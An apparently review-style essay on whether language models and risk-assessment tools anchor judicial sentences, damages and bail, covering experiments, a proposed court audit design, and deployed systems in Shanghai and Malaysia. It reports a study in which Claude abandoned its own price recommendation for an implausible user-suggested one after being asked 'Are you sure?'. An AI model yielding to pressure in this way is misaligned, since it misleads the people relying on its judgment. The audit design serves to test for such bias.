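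Irrelevant details matter more when a model has to choose a sum. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) described the same employment discrimination case with either an ordinary or a prestigious company as the defendant. ChatGPT 5 Instant awarded $12.5 million on average against the ordinary company and $24.8 million against the prestigious one. Gemini 2.5 Flash awarded $24.3 million and $74.5 million. Liu's benchmark, taken from human awards, is a ratio of three to one, so most of the models were less affected than people. A prestigious company may also be richer, which would be relevant if part of the sum was meant as punishment.

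The awards also varied widely between runs. Each prompt was repeated until it had produced ten valid answers, and Gemini's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million with no plaintiff's claim in the prompt. A court that asked once would get a single figure and not see how much the answers vary.

Liu's sentencing results were less extreme. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year more than a receptionist who did the same, whereas three other models' sentences differed by about three months or less in one direction or the other. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable sentence. Liu also tested the virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has harmed them. All five models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people. Liu did not ask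 for a sentence in that case, so it is unclear whether the higher rating would lead to a harsher sentence.

### The order of the evidence

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of the evidence affects models' responses. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had rated in an earlier study. Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Readers rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, and half of them also gave a rating after the first part.

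The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating part came last:

| Procedure | People | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, at the end | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| An extra rating halfway through | 1.77 | 1.80 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was much less sensitive to order than GPT-4o, but order still had some effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced the order effect by about 0.3 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its rating, had no reliable effect.

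The halfway rating made order matter more for both people and models. Anchoring on that rating does not explain the results. When GPT-4o read the exonerating part first, its halfway rating should have been low, and an anchor would have held the final rating down. Instead, the average final rating was higher with a halfway rating (6.04) than without one (4.77). Whatever the cause, asking a model for a provisional answer can change its final answer, so a clerk who asks for a rough figure before a considered one may get a different result from a clerk who asks once.

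### Stronger and weaker advocates

A demand normally comes with arguments, so a model might follow a number because the arguments for it are well written. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of advocacy matters. They used 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could reasonably support either side. Four models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides of each case. In each trial, a model acting as judge read the facts and opposing arguments from two different models, then named the winner.

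The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so a judge that was unaffected by the quality of the arguments should have picked each advocate about half the time. Their measure of persuadability is the distance from that half:

persuadability = |wins of advocate A − wins of advocate B| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the result is (75 − 25) ÷ 200 = 0.25. Over 24,000 trials with 20 versions of judge models, every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were mostly less persuadable than the open models, which matters because courts may prefer open models that they can run on their own computers.

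A low score isn't always good. Suttle and Lillis point out that a model may seem hard to persuade because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had one of the lowest scores with its reasoning set to the minimum. In some trials, the researchers also gave the advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped weaker advocates find the best points. The judges' preferences changed little, which suggests that they were responding partly to how well an argument was written.

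It is harder to say whether the models were too easily persuaded, because a judge should respond to a better argument and, as Suttle (2026) notes in *Judge Dread?*, nobody knows how human judges would do in the same test. The test cases were about who should win, not how much to award, so they don't show whether a skilled advocate can defend a higher demand more successfully. Even so, a party with a better lawyer, or a better model to draft its arguments, may gain more than its case deserves when a model assists the judge.

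Leaving out the defence's arguments can also bias a model. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which one model plays the defence lawyer, to counter models' lean towards guilty verdicts. Removing the defence lawyer raised the rate of wrong guilty verdicts from 23.2% to 38.8%. When the researchers kept the lawyer but removed the rules that tied the debate to the facts or to a fixed sequence of steps, the system acquitted far too often. A model given only a prosecutor's summary and demand may have a similar lean, but the researchers didn't test sentencing.

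### Simulated jurors

Some companies sell simulated juries to lawyers, who could use them to choose a damages claim before trial. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) repeated a mock jury study of a sexual assault case with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models put the probability of guilt at 63.56 out of 100 on average, compared with 58.82 for people, but gave guilty verdicts in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. A model's numerical estimate can therefore conflict with the decision it is supposed to support.

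Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, recruited hundreds of people to rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a ten-point scale. They asked models to answer as jurors with the same sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education. People differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, GPT-4.1 by 2.52, Gemini 2.5 by 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3.36. Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini rated it 0.81 points too high. Unlike in the Haifa test, the models were further from the human average than the people were, which is another reason not to generalise from a single comparison. Training an open model on the human answers improved its accuracy.

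### What remains untested

No published audit appears to have changed only the plaintiff's claim, the damages cap or the prosecutor's demand in a realistic case file and measured how far a language model's figure moved. The Jev experiment comes closest, but its anchor came from dice and the model chose its answers from a fixed scale. Liu changed the company and left out the plaintiff's claim. Pu and colleagues had real claims but withheld them from the model. Posner and Saran's case included a damages cap, but the model did not set an award.

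The tests above also used general-purpose models or models that researchers had trained themselves. Courts may buy a legal product that adds its own instructions, a database of cases and filters to a general model. Any of these could change the effect of a demand. A database search might weaken the effect by finding comparable awards, or strengthen it by finding cases that resemble the demand. A result for GPT-5.2 may not hold for a product built on GPT-5.2. Most of the models in these tests are also a year or more old.

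### An audit that a court could run

A court could fill much of this gap itself with a paired-prompt audit, which gives a model the same case several times and changes one detail. The following design is for sentencing.

1. The court chooses the exact product, version and settings that its judges would use, and writes the prompts as its clerks would write them. If judges will mainly ask for summaries or drafts, the audit tests those too, and records whether each party's figure appears and how prominently.

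2. A few experienced judges prepare about 40 case files that cover the court's usual work. The files should be new or heavily rewritten, because a model may have seen published cases and their outcomes in training. The court keeps them private so that a supplier can't tune its product to them.

3. The court runs each file without any demand, and uses the spread of the answers to choose a low and a high demand that are both lawful and plausible. It then makes five versions of the file. One has no figure, two contain the low and the high demand, and two contain the same figures with a note that a computer drew them at random. Everything else, including the place of the sentence with the figure, stays the same.

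4. Each version runs 50 times, always in a new conversation. This makes 40 × 5 × 50 = 10,000 answers, fewer than Suttle and Lillis collected. The court also counts refusals, because a model that declines to answer more often after a high demand would distort the averages.

5. For each file, the court calculates the anchoring index from the median answers to the high and low demands. It then compares both medians with the median for the version without a figure, to see which demand did the pulling.

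6. The court estimates the uncertainty from the 40 files and not from the 10,000 answers. Fifty answers to one file mostly show how the model treats that file. Kapetanovic and colleagues dealt with the same problem by resampling the texts that their models had graded. Here, the court would draw 40 files at random from its set, allowing repeats, recalculate the average index, and do this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

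The table shows what the results for four files might look like. All the figures are invented for illustration, and all sentences are in months:

| Illustrative case | Low and high demand | Median with no demand | Median after low demand | Median after high demand | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 12 and 36 | 20 | 18 | 24 | 0.25 |
| Fraud | 18 and 48 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.00 |
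| Assault | 24 and 64 | 36 | 34 | 54 | 0.50 |
| Drug supply | 30 and 60 | 40 | 37 | 46 | 0.30 |

The average index is about 0.26, but it doesn't show how far the sentence moved in the assault case, where the low demand reduced it by two months and the high demand added 18. Those 18 months would matter much more to a defendant than the average, so the court should decide before the audit what shift it will accept in any one case, as well as on average.

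The versions with random figures help interpret the index. If the model moves towards a prosecutor's demand but not towards a random number, it may be treating the demand as evidence, and the court must decide whether it wants that. If it moves equally towards both, the shift is an error. The random versions can't fully separate the two explanations, because the note about the computer may prompt the model to ignore the figure.

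Three further checks need only a subset of the files: reversing the order of the evidence and of the parties' submissions, adding the defence's figure, since real judges usually hear both, and continuing the conversation as a doubtful judge might. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" once often made Claude drop its own recommended price and adopt one the user had suggested, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT changed its answer more cautiously. A legal product whose first answer is not swayed by a demand could likewise move towards it in the second.

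For damages, the court would vary the plaintiff's claim in the same way but also report the ratio between the two awards, because the index can be low even when a higher claim multiplies the award. Testing the effect of a cap requires two sets of files. In cases worth far less than the cap, mentioning it should not change the award, so any increase is anchoring. In cases worth more than the cap, the audit checks that the model reduces the award to the legal limit.

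To find out whether the model anchors more than its own judges, the court would have to give the judges the same files without AI assistance and ask for a sentence in the same form. Each judge would see only one version of a case. Forty judges who each read ten files would provide 400 sentences, or two for each of the 200 versions. Two sentences per version are too few to say much about any one file, but the full set is enough to compare the averages roughly. The court would also need to repeat the model's part of the audit whenever the supplier changes the product, even if the name stays the same.

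## How a machine's recommendation moves the person who decides

An audit can show how far a demand shifts a model's figure, but the sentence also depends on what the judge does with that figure. Most of the evidence on this step comes from studies of risk scores, which are older and simpler than language models. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, usually made by adding up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. It doesn't propose a sentence, although some courts attach a recommendation to it, such as release without bail money. Risk scores suit research because a court can check later whether a released defendant reoffended, but there is no such check on whether 24 months was the right sentence.

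The studies test whether advice changes decisions and whether it makes them more accurate. Advice can do the first without the second: if it corrects ten wrong decisions and makes ten correct ones wrong, the error rate stays the same.

### Risk scores as anchors

Courts in many US states use risk scores such as the commercial product COMPAS. Two experiments tested how COMPAS affects people's own judgments of risk. Online workers read short profiles giving the age, sex, race, charge and criminal record of 40 people arrested in Florida. They rated each person's risk and predicted whether that person would commit another crime within two years.

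In the first experiment, 75 workers saw only the profiles, 75 also saw the real COMPAS scores, and 75 saw the scores with a warning that they might be unfair to minority offenders. The three groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, and chance could explain the differences. COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time, but seeing its scores did not make the workers measurably more accurate.

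The second experiment suggests that workers do not simply ignore the scores. New workers read the same profiles, with each score lowered by three points for one group and raised by three for the other, within a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the group with low scores and 5.96 in the group with high ones. The ratings differed by 2.08 points and the scores by at most six, so the anchoring index was at least 0.35. The researchers, who averaged over defendants, put it at 0.57. Even the lower figure matches the effect of a prosecutor's demand in the German experiments.

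It was partly reasonable for the workers to follow the score, because they knew only a few facts about each person, earned a bonus for accuracy, and had no sign that anyone had altered the numbers. A judge who has read the file and met the defendant has more information. But the experiment shows that if a score is wrong, people with little other information will repeat much of the error in their own ratings.

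### When the software is wrong

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo, Liberal and colleagues had lay people judge defendants using an AI that was sometimes wrong. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a risk tool for prisoners in Catalonia, where an official sees the tool's assessment and confirms or changes it.

The first experiment had 150 participants in Spain. They read three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. An invented AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment before they saw the assessment. Participants always chose between high, medium and low.

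| Result | AI first (76 people) | Own judgment first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct in the case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgment correct in both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
| Adopted the AI's wrong assessment | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Correct after confirming or changing the wrong assessment | 34.2% | 43.2% |

Of the 150 people, 25 adopted the AI's wrong assessment and 58 gave the correct answer at that step. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only option left, which was closer to the AI's answer than the evidence justified. A study that counts only full agreement with the AI would classify these 67 people as independent, although anchoring usually produces this kind of partial shift.

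In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them. This time people rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18.1 among people who judged first and 28.2 among those who saw the AI's assessment first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. The wrong advice therefore moved ratings by nine or ten points, even in cases that people could easily have judged alone.

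Correct advice made no reliable difference in that experiment, perhaps because the evidence was so clear that participants had little room to improve. Agudo and colleagues expect that more people would have followed the AI if the cases had been ambiguous. That matters for sentences and damages, where the facts seldom point to one figure.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

The results seem to support asking people to decide first, as do those of other experiments. In one, which Agudo and colleagues describe, Green and Chen (2019) asked people to estimate the probability that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who gave an estimate, saw the algorithm's figure and then answered again were more accurate than those who saw the figure first or not at all. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal.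 Those who had already chosen an ingredient were less likely to adopt a wrong suggestion from an AI, although some still did.

The benefit of judging first was smaller in Agudo's experiments, because it didn't last until the final answer. Among those who judged first, 66.2% were right before they saw the AI's wrong assessment and 43.2% were right afterwards. They ended up only nine percentage points ahead of the people who saw the AI's assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 31.3% of the people who judged first got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's assessment, compared with 29.5% of those who saw it first.

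The form of the question may explain part of the drop. Participants had to confirm or change the AI's assessment, which makes that assessment the starting point even for someone who already has an answer. A judge who writes down 24 months and then has to approve or amend a draft that says 36 would be in the same position. The result might be different if the judge's own figure stayed on the screen and the software had to show reasons for any different figure. Agudo and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion after the human decision and another person reviews any disagreement.

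Deciding before seeing the advice at least leaves a record of how far the advice moved people. Judge Bennett's proposal that judges write down a range before they see the guidelines has the same benefit.

### Experiments in which advice had little effect

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) found much less influence. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years, saw a computer program's prediction and could then change their own. They changed it in only 7% of cases, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026).

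The design gave people reasons to keep their answers, since they had already committed to them and the researchers told them that the program was right only 68% of the time. The 7% is also a share of all cases, including those in which the person and the program already agreed. If they agreed in two-thirds of cases, for example, people would have changed their answers in about a fifth of the disagreements. Since the answer was yes or no, the study could not detect people who became less sure without switching.

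Two Japanese experiments in Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, compared the influence of an AI with that of a judge. In each, about 1,700 people read about a killing and chose a point on a scale from a suspended sentence (1) to prison (8). For half the participants, a judge recommended prison and an AI with the same information recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were reversed.

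Which of them wanted prison made no detectable difference. The facts of the case mattered far more, with an average rating of 3.43 for a woman who killed a violent husband and 5.20 for one who killed a chronically ill husband because she was tired of living with him. More than half of the participants failed a test of whether they had read the story properly, so the main analyses include only 787 and 860 people.

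Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to see whether the effect was close to zero or the experiments had failed to detect it. In the first experiment, the effect was small enough to treat as zero. In the second, ratings were 0.24 points more lenient when the AI was the one asking for leniency, but the data can't show whether this small difference was due to chance.

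People in these experiments did not clearly prefer either adviser, but both may still have influenced them. Everyone saw one recommendation for prison and one against, so equal effects would cancel out, and no group decided without advice. The "AI" was also only a label, with no reasons attached. In an experiment by Hayashi and colleagues, cited by Watamura and colleagues, citizens acting as jurors followed sentencing requests from both human experts and an AI, and in some of the most serious decisions they followed the humans more.

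Judges' responses to risk information can also depend on the defendant's wealth. In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan had 340 judges each sentence the defendant in one of four versions of a case. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was poor or fairly affluent and whether the judge saw risk information. The information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant and more likely to imprison the poor one.

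Anchoring alone can't easily explain why the same information pushed decisions about the two defendants in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that judges usually see poverty as a reason to blame someone less, but that risk information shifts their focus from blame to risk, so they see poverty as a reason to expect more crime. They conclude that risk information can increase disparities in sentencing.

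### A randomised trial in a real court

From 2017 to 2019, researchers ran a trial of the Public Safety Assessment with real defendants in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses age and nine facts about criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or for release on a signed promise to return. Imai and colleagues report in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) that a court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, which in effect decided at random whether the judge saw the assessment.

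Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the results for 1,891 cases. Their counts show how the recommendation changed decisions:

| Outcome | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the software recommended cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the software recommended release | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
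| Cash bail in all cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |
| Judge and software agreed | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) |

Showing judges the recommendation hardly changed how many people had to pay bail, but it changed which people had to. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it more often, by 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They still disagreed with it in about 24% of cases, compared with 30% for judges who had not seen it, so seeing it removed a little under a fifth of the disagreements.

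The researchers could not observe every outcome they needed to tell whether decisions got better. If a judge demands bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have behaved well after release on a signature. But the number of people who had to pay bail unnecessarily equals everyone who would have behaved well, minus those whom the judge released and who did behave well. Because the assignment was random, the share who would have behaved well is about the same in both groups and cancels out in the comparison. The researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

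They found no significant difference. They also estimated that judges would have done worse by following every recommendation, mainly because the software recommended cash bail for too many people who posed no problem. The judges therefore had good reason to overrule it, and a court can't treat frequent disagreement as a sign that judges are misusing the tool.

The trial randomized cases, not judges, so the same judge handled cases with and without the assessment. A judge who learns from the assessment which facts count as risky may apply that lesson to cases without it, and the trial would understate the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this kind of problem with simulated judges, and the measured effect depends on how cases are divided among them.

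*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 2018 trial of the same tool in Polk County, Iowa, found more lenient decisions and also more high bail demands, with no change in the share of defendants who reoffended. These results come from a single county, so they can't settle the matter either. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a related trial in Utah, where judges used an online system and decided from the police statement, the charges and any criminal record they chose to look up. This is closer to how a judge would use a language model, since the judge never sees the defendant at that stage.

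### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended a punishment other than jail or prison for nonviolent offenders who scored below a cutoff. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. The two groups were otherwise alike, so a difference between their sentences must come from the recommendation. Those just below were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

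Judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, 38% of judges said they relied mainly on their own experience, and one commented, "I also don't go to psychics". The scores also seemed to influence sentences less over time.

Some of the overruling reflects a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added nine. Judges were six or seven percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score, probably because they think young people are less to blame. A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think prison would be unjust. Judges would have the same reason to overrule a language model that weighed risk, blame and deterrence differently than they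 do.

The recommendation also affected people who did not get one. It was meant to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison, but their overall imprisonment rate did not change, so judges must have become harsher towards those above the cutoff. For sex offenders, a high score could only raise the top of the recommended range, but sentences for rape fell by about 24%, apparently because judges treated a low score as support for leniency. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they worried about the backlash if someone they had released went on to commit a crime, and a low score helped them defend the decision.

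According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a later study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions found clearer benefits. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made drug offenders 16% more likely to avoid jail, fraud offenders 11% more likely and larceny offenders 6% more likely. Judges were less willing to follow the recommendation for Black defendants. When the judge accepted the recommendation, 14% of offenders reoffended, compared with almost 26% when the judge chose jail instead. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong to choose jail, because they may have noticed real warning signs. Jail may also have made reoffending more likely.

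In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) still find no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. Both groups of researchers agree that the recommendations changed sentences but disagree about whether the changes were beneficial.

### A score with and without a recommendation

In Kentucky, the effect of a recommendation can be separated from the effect of a risk score. Judges there already saw risk scores when they set bail. From June 2011, they also received a recommendation not to require money bail from defendants with low or moderate scores. The scoring method did not change. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50%, or 10 to 15 percentage points.

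The judges learned nothing new about risk from the change, so the recommendation must have affected their decisions some other way. Albright argues that it shielded them from some of the blame if a defendant they released committed a violent crime, because the legislature had introduced the recommendation. This matches what judges said in Virginia. The recommendation might also have acted as an anchor or a default, and the data can't fully separate these explanations.

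Judges in areas with more Black defendants followed the recommendation less, so using it widened the gap between Black and white defendants with the same score. A tool can therefore increase racial disparity in a court system even if it gives the same recommendation for the same score.

### The case that judges do not over-rely

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed English-language research from 2010 to 2025 and concluded that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They found no sign that judges rely too much on the software. Their best support is the Dane County trial, the frequent overruling of the tools in several places, and the declining influence of Virginia's scores. The decline in Virginia matters because automation bias should presumably grow as people get used to a tool.

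Nielsen and colleagues also cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that risk tools slightly reduced imprisonment. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and Nielsen and colleagues note that the effect was no longer statistically significant when the high-risk studies were excluded.

Judges also overrule the software with mixed success. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. Those judges took account of violent charges and aggravating circumstances. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which does little to predict misconduct.

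The review gives good reason to doubt that judges generally obey risk scores, but it is weaker evidence that the scores have no influence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in Dane County who saw the recommendation followed it 70% of the time. In the trial's own table, however, 70% is the rate for judges who had not seen it, and the rate for those who had is 76%. The difference between the two rates shows the recommendation's influence, and either rate alone is little evidence of it. Figures from working systems have the same problem. RisCanvi's users reportedly accept 97% of its assessments, but they might have reached most of them anyway.

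The researchers say that their literature search for the review was not exhaustive, that nearly all the evidence is American, and that high-quality studies cover only a few tools. They also left out software that writes documents.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because participants saw the machine's output at different points. The workers in the COMPAS experiment saw the score before they answered, and Grgić-Hlača's participants saw the prediction afterwards. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because Agudo's participants who judged first were still misled later.

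The studies also differed in what participants knew about the software's accuracy. Grgić-Hlača's participants knew that the program was wrong in about a third of cases. Agudo's AI was wrong at the same rate, but nobody told the participants. No experiment here varied only this information, so its importance is uncertain. A court could not supply such an error rate for proposed sentences.

Unlike online workers, judges have a reputation to protect, experience of similar cases and more information than a short text. This should make them harder to move, although they may also welcome a recommendation that shields them from blame. Professional experience alone may not protect them, since legal professionals in the German dice experiments moved towards numbers that they knew to be random.

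The scale researchers used to measure influence matters at least as much. The Dane County analysis treated bail as a choice between two options, so a recommendation had a visible effect only if it changed which one the judge chose. Agudo's second experiment used a scale of 0 to 100 and found shifts of nine or ten points. Prison terms and damages are also set on fine scales, so an influence too small to change a yes-or-no decision can still add weeks to a sentence.

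### From a score to a draft with a figure

A risk score is a different kind of number from the sentence a judge has to choose, and a score of 7 out of 10 doesn't correspond to a particular number of months. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis found that anchors have less effect when they are on a different dimension from the answer, so it makes sense that risk scores move sentences only modestly. A language model, however, can propose 36 months, which the judge can adopt directly. Kentucky's experience suggests that this difference is important, since decisions there changed when judges got advice on what to do in addition to the score they already had.

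A draft also comes with reasons, which the judge would otherwise have to write. If the draft recommends 36 months, a judge who prefers 24 has to rewrite the paragraphs that justify 36, which takes much more effort than overruling a score. But reasons also give a careful reader something to check, and a draft that relies on a conviction the defendant doesn't have may put the judge on guard in a way that a bare number can't.

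Judges had a good argument for departing from risk scores because the scores ignore much, including remorse, family circumstances and most of the facts of the crime. A language model may have read the whole file and may mention all of these. That may well make its advice better, but it will also make it harder for judges to say what the software has missed. A language model may also give judges less protection from blame. In Kentucky the legislature backed the recommendation, whereas a judge who followed a chatbot into a bad decision might attract more criticism than one who had used no software.

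Nielsen and colleagues tested something closer to this kind of assistance in an experiment with 206 US law students. The students read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Some saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw highlighting on the passages that had most influenced the AI's summary, some saw both, and some saw neither.

Highlighting cut the time students needed by 30%, with no loss of quality. Summaries alone changed neither speed nor quality, and the two together saved less time than highlighting alone. The researchers also asked the students to rate whether the plaintiff deserved to win, to see whether the AI would distort their judgment. The assistance did not affect the quality measures that included this rating.

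That is mildly reassuring, since at least one of the summaries was slanted. It stated as fact that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff because of his race, though a complaint contains only one side's allegations. But the students had the full document, and a busy judge may read only the summary. The researchers also used only cases in which two lawyers had rated the AI's summary as ready to publish, which was true of 58 out of 100, so the experiment can't show how readers respond to a poor summary. It also could not test anchoring, because none of the three summaries contained a sum of money.

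Nielsen and colleagues also describe a study in which Choi and colleagues (2024) gave law students a language model for four realistic drafting tasks. The students worked faster, sometimes much faster, while the quality of their work changed little or not at all. No one in either experiment was asked to choose a sentence or an award.

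## Courts that already use AI recommendations and drafts

Courts in several countries already use AI in real cases. Unlike US risk scores, some of these systems recommend a sentence that a judge can adopt directly. Others find precedents and draft parts of the judgment. China was an early adopter, and a court in Zibo, Shandong, introduced sentencing software in 2006. Most of the published evidence on these systems concerns how fast courts work or how often judges agree with a recommendation. Very little concerns the length of sentences or the size of damages awards.

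### Shanghai's 206 system

The Shanghai High People's Court developed the 206 system with the Chinese AI company iFlyTek. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, part of a University of Oxford guide to AI in criminal justice, more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 iFlyTek staff. Much of the early work went into automatic checks for missing evidence. The system also learns from old case files, which contain the punishment the statute allows, the sentence the court imposed and the circumstances that affected it.

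In *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor uses the system. The prosecutor enters the details of a case, such as a theft, and the system takes account of more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It then displays similar cases, a recommendation on whether to detain the suspect, and a likely sentence. Judges can also consult the system.

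Defendants can also hear the system's prediction. About 87% of criminal cases in China go through a plea leniency procedure, in which defendants who admit guilt can get a lighter sentence. Prosecutors may tell a defendant that the system predicts three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. The defendant may then think three years is a good offer even if a court would have imposed two. Defence lawyers can't use the system and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it, so it is hard for them to argue that the range is too high.

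Wu and Lin analysed data from Shanghai's prosecution service and found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support and 65.6% of those they made without it. In Wu and Lin's fieldwork, prosecutors found it very hard to depart from the system's figure if they saw it first, even when the facts might have justified a different sentence.

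### Why the acceptance gap doesn't show anchoring

Together, these findings don't establish that the system anchors judges, because the fieldwork is about prosecutors and only the acceptance rates are about judges. Judges may accept more AI-supported recommendations because those recommendations are closer to what they would have imposed anyway. That would not be surprising, since the system learned from judges' past sentences.

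Suppose each judge privately settles on a sentence and accepts any recommendation within two months of it. Without the system, 66 out of 100 recommendations fall within that margin. With it, prosecutors get better at predicting judges, and 76 do. Acceptance rises by ten percentage points, about the same as in Shanghai, although no judge has changed a sentence. The system may have anchored the prosecutors, but the acceptance rate would be the same if they had learned from it instead.

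Cases with and without AI support may also differ. Wu and Lin do not report that AI support was randomly assigned. If prosecutors used it more for common offences with predictable sentences, judges would have accepted more of those recommendations even without the software. Judges can also consult the same system, so a judge and a prosecutor may agree simply because both have seen its figure.

Whether a recommendation is an exact sentence or a range may also matter. Lin and Li, in *Bindingness or Determinacy*, studied 32,916 drunk-driving judgments to find out why Chinese judges so often adopt what prosecutors propose. Under a 2018 rule, courts should generally adopt the recommendation when a defendant admits guilt. Judges adopted recommendations at extremely high rates both before and after the change, so the rule does not explain the pattern. After controlling for other differences between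 the cases, Lin and Li found that a recommendation of one specific sentence influenced judges differently from a range. They suggest that prosecutors and judges had come to share a view of the usual sentence for drunk driving, and that the exact figure then acted as an anchor.

Their study, which isn't about AI, suggests another possible cause of a gap like Shanghai's. If prosecutors who see a predicted sentence propose exact figures more often, judges may follow those figures more closely, regardless of their source. A range from the same software might have less effect.

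Some judges may also follow a recommendation because departing from it is a nuisance. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* reports from fieldwork that some Chinese courts use software that raises an alert when a draft judgment departs from earlier rulings, and that judges must justify the departure to the court's leaders before proceeding. The High People's Court of Jiangsu province has a platform that predicts a sentence and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from it by more than a fixed threshold. To avoid the warning, a judge may impose the predicted sentence while still thinking it wrong. Neither account mentions judges in Shanghai facing such alerts, so this explanation may not apply there.

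Judges rejected 34.4% of the recommendations without AI support and 24.2% of those with it, and anchoring could account for some of the difference. The rejection rate also would not capture anchoring when a judge rejects a recommendation of 36 months but imposes 32 instead of the 24 the judge would otherwise have imposed.

### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Malaysia's judiciary developed a sentencing tool with a company called Sarawak Information Systems. A magistrate in Kota Kinabalu, Sabah, first used it in February 2020 in drug cases. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026), judges and magistrates enter the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the quantity of any drugs involved. The tool then displays a recommended sentencing range.

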